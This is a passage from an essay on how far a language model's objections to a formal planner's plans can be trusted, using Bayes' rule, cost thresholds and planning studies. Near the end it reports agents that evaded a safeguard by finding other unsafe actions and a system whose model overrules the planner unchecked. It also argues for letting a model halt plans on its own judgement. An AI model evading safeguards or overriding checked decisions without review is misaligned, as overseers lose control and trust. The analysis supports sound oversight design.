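The reason behind the verdict can still be worth reading. A language model that rejects the milk plan because the fridge door is shut has found a fault in the domain model, but described it as a fault in the plan. The domain model does track which blocks are clear, and VAL has already checked this, so an objection that block B isn't clear would matter only if the language model had seen the real table and meant that the planner started from the wrong initial state.

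The opposite disagreement, where the model approves a plan that VAL rejects, should be rare with a formal planner because its plans normally pass. It can happen if somebody edits the plan afterwards or the planner has a bug. A person can confirm the rejection from VAL's error message in a minute or two.

A plan that VAL rejects might still work in reality if the domain model is too strict, for example because it includes unnecessary preconditions. *Text2World* reports such preconditions in about 11% of the samples in its analysis of faulty domain models written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a language model's approval of a rejected plan is weak evidence that it has detected such a fault, since language models often approve plans they have hardly checked.

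### When the planner finds no plan

A planner that returns no plan has usually just run out of time or memory, so a language model that then offers one doesn't contradict it.

Until recently, a language model's objection gave little reason to doubt a planner's plan. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine language models and the planner Fast Downward on 93 problems from five domains. Fast Downward, which had ten minutes per problem, solved 91. The best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, each solved 59.

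Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reached a very different result with newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (first posted in November 2025 and since revised). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. The models received the PDDL files and had one attempt at each task, without tools. The planners, which included two winners of the 2023 competition (Scorpion Maidu and DecStar), had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The researchers also repeated the test with all the names replaced by random strings, which doesn't affect the planners.

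| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu could easily be chance. The results for each domain are more informative, because they show that the two systems succeeded on different tasks. Gemini solved 44 of the tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with Maidu's 23, but only 16 of the tasks about planetary rovers, compared with Maidu's 31. The differences across all domains imply that Gemini solved at least 45 tasks that Maidu didn't, and Maidu at least 34 that Gemini didn't, so together they solved at least 279. A language model can therefore be a useful second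 source of plans when a planner times out.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were random. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains anyway, for example by working out that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. The drop was seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the other four, so recognising a domain can't be the main reason for its high score.

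The comparison favors the models in computing resources. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds when they succeeded, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. With more time or memory, the planners might solve some of the tasks they failed. Any valid plan counted as a solution, so the results don't show whether a model can find the shortest one.

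VAL checked every plan, so the scores don't measure how well the models judge plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks. If it had returned a complete plan each time, nearly a third of its plans would have been invalid, and without VAL the user wouldn't have known which ones. With VAL, an invalid plan wastes only the time and money spent on it. Corrêa and colleagues never asked a model to judge a planner's plan, so their results support using models to propose plans but give no reason to trust the models' objections.

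### What is an objection to the domain model worth?

VAL can't check a language model's objection that the domain model or the goal is wrong, because VAL takes both as given. Without outside evidence, we can only estimate how likely the objection is to be right. This likelihood depends on three rates: how often the planner's plans rest on a faulty domain model, how often the language model catches such a fault (the catch rate), and how often it objects when nothing is wrong (the false alarm rate).

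Here is a hypothetical example, with these assumptions:

- A planner produces 1,000 plans, all valid under the domain model it used.
- 50 of them, or 5%, rest on a faulty domain model.
- The language model objects to 30 of those 50, a catch rate of 60%.
- It also objects to either 15.5% or 0.35% of the 950 plans that rest on a sound domain model.

| | False alarm rate of 15.5% | False alarm rate of 0.35% |
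|---|---|---|
| Correct objections | 30 | 30 |
| False alarms | 147 | 3 |
| Share of objections that are right | 17% | 90% |
| Faulty plans with no objection | 20 | 20 |

The calculation is Bayes' rule. If b is the share of plans that rest on a faulty domain model, c the catch rate and a the false alarm rate, the share of objections that are right is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)a)

Sound plans outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1 in this example, so the catch rate must be at least 19 times the false alarm rate for an objection to be at least as likely to be right as wrong. With a catch rate of 60%, the false alarm rate could be no higher than about 3%.

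The two false alarm rates come from experiments that tested whether models could recognize valid plans, not whether they could tell if the domain model was right. GPT-4 called 15.5% of valid Blocksworld plans invalid in the study by Stechly and colleagues, and GPT-5 did so with 0.35% of the valid plans in the study by Ramani and colleagues.

False alarms are probably more common when a language model judges a domain model than when it judges whether a plan is valid. A validity check has a definite end, but a critic can always find something that a domain model leaves out. Blocksworld ignores the chance that the hand drops a block, and most delivery domains ignore traffic. Objections to such omissions are true but often irrelevant, because the simplification is deliberate and does no harm.

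The 5% is also an assumption. It may be too high for a domain model that engineers have used for years, and it is certainly too low for many that language models write. In *Text2World*, 65 of the 101 domain models that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote had errors of meaning, and another 12 had syntax errors. Dantas and colleagues warn that verification built on such translations risks false assurance. If half of the plans rested on faulty domain models, about 79% of the objections would be right, even with the 15.5% false alarm rate. The same objection therefore deserves more attention when nobody has tested the domain model.

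### Has anyone measured the catch rate?

No published study appears to have measured how often a current language model detects that a planner's plan is based on a faulty domain model. Two small experiments come close, although in both the language model mainly judged a PDDL description rather than a plan.

In a preliminary experiment in *Text2World*, a language model judged domain files little better than chance. It caught 45.0% of the faulty files, and 56.2% of its objections were right. If the test had equal numbers of faulty and sound files, the model wrongly objected to about 35% of the sound ones.

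The other comes from Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a correct domain file and had it write PDDL problem files from task descriptions. The same model, acting as a critic, then judged whether each file matched its description. The researchers checked 24 of these verdicts by hand. The model had rejected four of the seven files that misstated the task and eight of the 17 that were faithful.

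| Experiment | Faulty files caught | Sound files rejected | Share of objections right if 5% of files are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Text2World* (domain files) | 45% | about 35% | 6% |
| Rosa and colleagues (problem files) | 57% | 47% | 6% |

At these rates, an objection would raise the chance of a fault from 5% to about 6%, so the user would learn almost nothing from it. However, neither experiment used a leading model of 2026. With only 24 verdicts, GPT-4.1 mini's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%, and its false alarm rate from about 25% to 70%.

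Rosa and colleagues give an example of each kind of mistake. In one task, a rover had to collect a soil sample and recharge as few times as possible. The generated file left out the instruction to minimise recharging, and the critic accepted it. A planner could then produce a plan that recharged the rover more often than necessary, and VAL would still accept it. In the other task, the critic rejected a correct file for describing a crate as both "clear" and standing on another crate. The critic treated these descriptions as contradictory, but "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate.

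False objections like that one may also have introduced errors into correct files. On 60 depot, delivery and satellite problems, the share of files that matched the reference version fell from 66.7% to 56.7% after GPT-4.1 mini revised them in response to feedback. Some of the altered files may still have described the task correctly, since any difference in the listed facts counts as a mismatch.

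Rosa and colleagues also ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7. With one solved example in the prompt, the system accepted all 60 files it produced for the problems with time or quantities, although only 13 matched the reference. It rejected no matching final file on these problems or on the depot, delivery and satellite problems. This suggests fewer false alarms than with GPT-4.1 mini, but a critic that accepts almost everything will rarely raise one. Rosa and colleagues report a manual check only for GPT-4.1 mini, so we don't know how many of the mismatched files were actually wrong.

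### Can a model find the fault if it knows there is one?

Recent models are much better at locating a fault when researchers have told them that one exists. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) used 12 competition domains that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. Each model read a damaged domain file and proposed repairs. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, found 83% of the damage, and 93% of its proposed repairs were correct. A symbolic repair program found 41%, and 69% of its repairs were correct.

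The symbolic program had test plans, including some that should succeed and others that should fail, but it couldn't use the meaning of the names. A language model can guess from the name alone that an action called "unlock" should require a key. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading.

These figures don't give the rates needed for Bayes' rule, because all 12 domains were damaged and the prompt included that fact. We don't know how often GLM 5.2 would "repair" a sound domain. It may also have memorized the originals, which are public. The task was narrower than finding any gap in a domain model, because repairs could only use facts that the domain file already defined.

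Finding most of the damage also did not guarantee a working domain model. After GLM 5.2's repairs, the domains passed 82% of the test plans on average, and one passed only 6%. The symbolic program's repairs pass every test by design.

An older study shows that a model can also be right that something is wrong but suggest an implausible fix. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) made planning problems unsolvable by deleting facts from the initial state, then asked GPT-4 to suggest changes to that state. Its suggestions made 399 of 564 problems solvable, but only 136 of those suggestions were reasonable by the researchers' definition. For instance, if a robot vacuum cleaner can't reach a room, moving a chair out of its way is reasonable, but removing a wall isn't. When GPT-4 also received a plan that the revised problem had to allow, 493 of 563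 suggestions worked and 264 were reasonable.

### Evidence from software specifications

Programmers face a similar problem when they prove that code meets a formal specification, since the proof can't show that the specification describes what they want. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a study of translations into formal logic, found that language models used as judges caught obvious fabrications but missed subtler changes, such as an altered premise.

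*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with recent models and a larger sample. Part of the benchmark pairs English requirements with 362 specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The requirement and the specification disagree in 182 of the pairs, but the verifier accepts every program.

When asked only whether the two sides of each pair agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disputed 20% of the faithful pairs. Its overall score implies that it caught about 88% of the faulty ones. That is far better than the results for PDDL files, but if 5% of specifications were faulty, only 19% of its objections would be right.

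Amster and colleagues got better results by splitting the work. One model translated the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, so the requirement couldn't influence its reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the translation with the requirement. The method caught 94.5% of the faulty requirement-specification pairs and disputed about 8% of the faithful ones. At those rates, 37% of objections would be right if 5% of specifications were faulty. When the judge also saw the specification, the benefit of splitting the work was smaller for stronger judges and almost zero for the strongest. The same approach could work for PDDL, but the study didn't test that.

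To test this directly for planning, researchers would have a planner produce plans from sound domain models and from ones with realistic faults. They would then give a language model each plan and a description of the real situation, and count the faults it catches and the false alarms it raises. They would need many sound cases, because even if the language model raised no false alarms on 300 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%. At that rate, if 5% of plans came from faulty domain models and the language model caught 60% of those, about one in four of its objections would be wrong.

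## What powers over a planner does the evidence support?

Once a language model has objected to a planner's plan, something has to happen next. At one extreme, a log stores the objection and the plan runs anyway. At the other, the model's verdict replaces the planner's. Here are five possible arrangements:

| What happens after an objection | The error that does the damage | Evidence for the arrangement |
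|---|---|---|
| A log records it and the plan runs | A correct objection goes unread until the plan has failed | Needs little, because a false alarm costs almost nothing |
| The plan stops and a person looks at it | False alarms waste the person's time | Good enough where delay is cheap |
| The domain model changes and the planner runs again | A wrong change, which the planner and VAL then take as true | Single demonstrations; good accuracy at translating goals |
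| The model's own plan runs if a sound verifier accepts it | A fault in the domain model, which affects the planner's plans too | Strong, because VAL catches the model's invalid plans |
| The model's verdict prevails | Any mistake in the model's judgement or its replacement plan | Very little |

### When is an objection worth acting on?

The answer depends on how likely the objection is to be right and on the cost of each possible mistake. Let q be the chance that it is right, C the cost of a needless intervention, and L the cost of letting a bad plan run. Acting on the objection wastes C if it is wrong, an expected cost of (1 − q)C. Ignoring it costs L if it is right, an expected cost of qL. Acting is therefore cheaper when

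q > C / (C + L)

Stopping a bad plan also takes time, so L should be the loss from the plan minus the loss from the delay. The rule assumes that whoever reviews the plan will recognise a real fault. If they recognise only half of the real faults, the threshold doubles.

Suppose a household robot is about to tidy a kitchen. Asking its owner takes €5 worth of time, and a bad plan causes €50 of breakages. The robot should stop and ask if the chance that an objection is right exceeds 5 / 50, or 10%. In the earlier Bayes example, 5% of plans rested on a faulty domain model, the false alarm rate was 15.5%, and 17% of objections were right, which is enough to justify asking. Of the 823 plans that drew no objection, 20 (2.4%) were faulty, so the robot should carry out plans that draw no objection without asking.

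Delay can also be expensive. Suppose a delivery company plans its routes just before its vans leave. Holding the vans costs €3,000 in late deliveries, and running a bad plan costs €2,000 more than that in extra driving. The threshold is now 3,000 / (3,000 + 2,000), or 60%, so the company should ignore a model whose objections are right 17% of the time but act on objections from the model with the 0.35% false alarm rate, which were right 90% of the time in the same example.

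When a bad plan could injure someone, L is so large that the rule's threshold may fall below 1%. In the example, even the plans the language model did not object to were faulty more often than that, so a person would have to check every plan.

### Recording objections and stopping for a person

All these calculations need the rates for a particular planner and model, which an operator will rarely know at the start. Logging the model's objections is an easy way to estimate them, provided someone later checks a sample of the plans, including some that drew no objection. Checking only the disputed plans would show how many objections were right but not how many faults the model missed.

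Pausing for human review prevents some of the failures that a log can only record. But with the 15.5% false alarm rate, five out of six pauses in the example would be unnecessary, and the reviewer might stop reading the objections carefully.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, studied how to ration a reviewer's time. A weak check, such as a language model's confidence that an answer is right, is a score between 0 and 1 that takes few resources to produce but is unreliable. A strong check, such as inspection by a person, is trusted but takes more resources. The system can accept each answer, reject it or request a strong check.

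Suppose the strong check costs €5, running a bad plan costs €50, and throwing away a good one costs €20. If the score w is the chance that the plan is good, the expected costs are:

- €50 × (1 − w) for accepting the plan
- €20 × w for rejecting it
- €5 for a strong check

Accepting the plan has the lowest expected loss when the score is above 0.9, rejecting it does when the score is below 0.25, and running the strong check does in between. The upper limit matches the kitchen robot's threshold, since a score of 0.9 means a 10% chance that the plan is bad.

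Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy always has two thresholds like these if the weak check is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. But if 95% of plans are good, a check that scores every plan at 0.95 is calibrated and still useless. The weak check must also be sharp, meaning that it often gives scores near 0 or 1.

Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that doesn't rely on calibration. It adjusts the thresholds using the results of strong checks, keeping wrong acceptances and wrong rejections close to chosen limits. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases for a strong check, because confident mistakes would otherwise go undetected.

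They tested it on maths problems and small Sudoku puzzles. The Sudoku results show what the weak check saved:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error limits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

The algorithm needed 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. On the hardest maths problems, where the weak scores were less decisive, it solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem.

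An operator could use a similar policy to decide when a person should review a plan that a language model has flagged, but the experiments didn't include plans from a formal planner. The algorithm also limits errors only on average, so it could still wrongly accept many plans of a rare and dangerous kind. An operator should probably send all plans of that kind to a person, whatever their score.

### Letting the model propose and a verifier decide

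Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a division of labour in which language models suggest plans but can't approve them. The framework works as follows:

1. A language model writes a candidate plan.
2. Sound critics test the hard constraints. For a PDDL problem, this can be VAL, while other programs might check times or resources.
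3. Softer critics, which can be language models, comment on matters such as style and the user's preferences.
4. A controller combines the complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

A plan counts as a solution once all the hard critics accept it. A language model's complaint about style can therefore lead to a better plan, but it doesn't have to block a correct one.

Language models in the framework also translate plans into the formats that the critics need, help experts write domain models, and help users complete vague requests. People take part once per domain and once per problem, but not in the loop itself. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that checking every round would take people too much time. They also warn of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. A person who keeps prompting a model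 may likewise steer it to the right answer without noticing.

Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, applied the idea to 180 requests for travel plans. Each request came with the necessary information about flights, hotels and restaurants. The hard constraints included the user's budget, and the "commonsense" ones included visiting a variety of restaurants. The format critics checked that a program could read the plan. The model had up to ten rounds:

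| Model | Critics | Plans that met every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 4.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | All | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Format only | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hard constraints only | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Commonsense only | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | All | 5.0% |

With GPT-4 Turbo, the critics raised the number of successful plans from 8 to 37, which is too large a gain to be chance. The partial sets of critics differ by only one to three plans, too few to tell us much.

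Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmark's own scoring rules as critics, so with all the critics in place, the loop couldn't approve a plan that the benchmark would reject. GPT-4 Turbo didn't find an acceptable plan within ten rounds for nearly 80% of requests. A user would much rather be told that no plan has passed than receive an approved plan that breaks the budget.

The critic that adds up the costs was among those that rejected plans most often. It would also have caught the €25 overspend in the Lisbon example, once somebody had decided whether meals count towards the budget. GPT-4 Turbo wrote usable code for several critics, including this one, and most of it needed only small corrections. This is a promising way to use a model's judgement, because a person can review the code once and it then applies the same test to every plan.

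The travel results come from models from early 2024, and later models are far better at proposing plans. On the 360 competition-style tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, close behind the best planners. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. VAL can check a plan of that length, which a person could hardly do by hand. The same safeguard applies to weak and strong models, although strong models will more often propose something useful.

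A formal planner is still much cheaper to run when it can solve the problem, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge. It is also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, according to Corrêa and colleagues. If both systems produce a valid plan, a program can compare the plans' costs. So the language model's plan is mainly useful when the planner has run out of time, or when that plan avoids a problem the domain model doesn't cover.

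### Adding preconditions, subgoals and actions

A language model can also object by proposing a change to the planner's input. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 add missing conditions and goals to a handwritten domain model. Claude acts as an occasional adviser, and the planner always tries a new problem first. If the planner finds no plan, Claude looks for a gap in the domain model to repair, and the planner runs again with the repaired model. If the planner finds a plan, Claude reviews it for common sense.

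In the first demonstration, a robot had to heat a bowl of soup and return it to the kitchen counter. Bachner and Gamliel had removed the action that starts the microwave, so the planner correctly reported that no plan existed. Claude identified that no action could turn the microwave on and proposed one.

Claude's reply also included a plan. As printed, the plan turns the microwave on while its door is open and ends without putting the soup back on the counter, although the paper describes it as complete and correct. Those mistakes do no harm in this part of the system because only the repair goes into the domain model and the planner writes the plan itself. A system that ran Claude's plan would have repeated both. The demonstration is therefore a good argument for giving a model's suggestion to the planner.

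In the second demonstration, a robot had to take a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table. Two planners found seven-step plans that left the fridge open, since the goal didn't mention the door. Claude added a step to close it. When Bachner and Gamliel then gave the planners a small reward for closing the fridge, the planners produced the eight-step plan themselves. Bachner and Gamliel also write that plan length stayed within 5% of the original, which can't be right because eight steps is 14% more than seven.

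Adding a precondition or a goal, such as closing the fridge, is one of the safer changes a language model can make to a domain model, as long as it uses only facts the domain model already contains. Every plan that is valid after the change was also valid before it, so VAL can check the new plan against the original files. A mistaken addition can make the plan longer or leave the planner with no plan, but it can't make an invalid plan pass.

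If the language model instead removes a precondition or invents an action, the planner can find plans that the original domain model would reject. For example, a robot without a finger to press the button might receive a plan that depends on turning the microwave on. The invented action in the demonstration was a safe guess only because the researchers had just deleted a real one. Someone who knows the robot should therefore approve such changes before the planner uses them.

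### Can models turn an objection into correct PDDL?

Even a correct objection does harm if the model writes the wrong change. How often the model makes this mistake depends heavily on what it has to translate. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark on which models write whole problem files for three simple domains, reports that 94.4% of GPT-4o's files looked valid but only 24.8% were correct.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) set a much easier task in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They gave six models from 2025 a correct domain file, a list of objects and one goal at a time in ordinary language. Of the 90 goals, 45 could be expressed in PDDL with the available facts and objects. For the other 45, the correct answer was that the goal could not be expressed.

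The models answered correctly for 92% to 96% of the 90 goals. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 goals that PDDL couldn't express. The published totals also imply that each model wrote a PDDL goal with the wrong meaning for at most two of the other 45. Together, these mistakes would have given a planner the wrong goal in three to five of each model's 90 answers.

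The errors on inexpressible goals are more relevant here, because people often object to a plan when the domain model leaves something out. If the domain model contains no fact about fridge doors, nobody can express "the door must be closed" without first extending it. A language model that uses the nearest available fact instead gives the planner a goal that looks correct but means something different.

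The results may also make the models look somewhat better than they are. Balyo and colleagues all work for Filuta AI, whose employees wrote the test goals. They also refined the prompt after earlier trials, apparently on some of the same material. With an earlier prompt, the models invented many more goals. The final prompt listed reasons why a goal might be impossible to express and told the models how to report this. A prompt for translating objections should probably include a similar option.

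Language models are also getting better at writing whole problem files, though the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, a planner could read 76% of the files written by a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and it solved 10% of those. After training, and with up to five rounds of feedback from the planner, these figures rose to 85% and 81%. Almost all of the gain came from the training.

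But a file that the planner can solve isn't necessarily faithful to the request. Planner feedback can reveal that a delivery problem lacks a road between two towns, because the missing road makes the problem unsolvable, but it won't reveal a road that the model invented. The study also compared the generated files with reference versions, but the feedback could improve only their solvability.

An objection helps only if the model identifies a real fault and writes the correct change. If 90% of its objections are right and it translates 95% of those into correct changes, about 86% of its changes will fix a real fault. If it translates only 25% correctly, that falls to about 22%. VAL can't find the bad changes, but testing the new version on plans that are known to work or fail would expose some of them.

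### Should the model's verdict ever prevail?

The best argument for letting a model overrule a planner concerns faults that neither the planner nor VAL can detect. The domain model may be incomplete, as in the milk example. Circumstances may have changed, as when a bridge closes after someone wrote the initial state. Or the planner may have been given the wrong goal, such as delivering a parcel to a customer's old address. In each case, the plan is valid but will still fail. A language model given the camera image, the traffic report or the customer's latest message has information that the planner lacks.

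If a plan is about to do serious harm and nobody is available to ask, it makes sense to let such an objection stop the plan. The cost rule supports this even when most objections are wrong, provided stopping is safe. A vehicle that halts on a railway crossing, for example, may be worse off than one that follows a poor plan.

Replacing a plan with the language model's own is riskier than stopping it, because the replacement can be bad too. If all bad plans do equal damage, replacing the plan helps only when the objection is more likely to be right than the replacement is to be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nearly a third of the tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues. On problems that hard, a model whose objections are right 17% of the time could easily do more harm than good by running its own plans unchecked. Checking replacements with VAL removes the invalid ones, so it is worth doing even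 when the original domain model is in doubt.

When language models write both a plan and the specification used to check it, it's unclear which to believe if the two disagree. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) built a system for farm robots in which Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan from a request in ordinary language. A separate copy of the model, which can't see the plan, turns the same request into a formal specification. GPT-5 looks at example runs that satisfy the specification and decides whether they match the request. If it approves them, a model checker tests the plan against the specification.

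Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 requests five times each, and the system produced a correct, verified plan in 63 of 70 attempts. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved ten of them. When GPT-5 rejected the example runs, the system treated the specification as wrong, and when the model checker then found a mismatch, it treated the plan as wrong. The system had to assign the error to one or the other because otherwise both copies of Claude kept changing their answers. Zuzuárregui and Carpin acknowledge that GPT-5 could be wrong instead.

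Agreement between the models didn't guarantee a sensible plan either. One farmer asked the robot to plant a row 300 feet long, but his field measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had these dimensions and still sent the robot past the edge. The results list what seems to be the same request, for 300 feet of long beans, with a 100% success rate. The plan and the specification presumably agreed because both repeated the farmer's mistake.

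Even a correct veto may not lead to a completed task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that use software tools to carry out transactions for customers. A safeguard blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, but the agents kept finding other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a safety violation or a mistake. This is a single result, and the agents weren't formal planners. A planner that receives the objection as a new constraint will look for a plan that satisfies it, but a veto alone gives it no information about what to change.

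Bachner and Gamliel describe a system in which a language model overrules a formal planner. If Claude finds fault with the planner's plan, it writes a corrected version, which the system stores and returns without another check. The system also reuses the stored version for every later request with the same starting state and goal, so one bad correction could cause repeated failures. Running VAL once on each correction before storing it would catch the invalid ones.

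However, their experiments don't show whether this power helps. The beer task is the only example in the main text where a model improves on a planner's successful plan, and the results table attributes the eight-step plan to the language model working alone, so it is unclear whether the system's review step produced it. The abstract claims more valid plans and a higher success rate than a planner without the language model, but the main text supports this only with individual demonstrations. A direct test would run the same planner on many tasks, some with faulty domain models, and count how many failures the model's corrections prevented and how many they caused.
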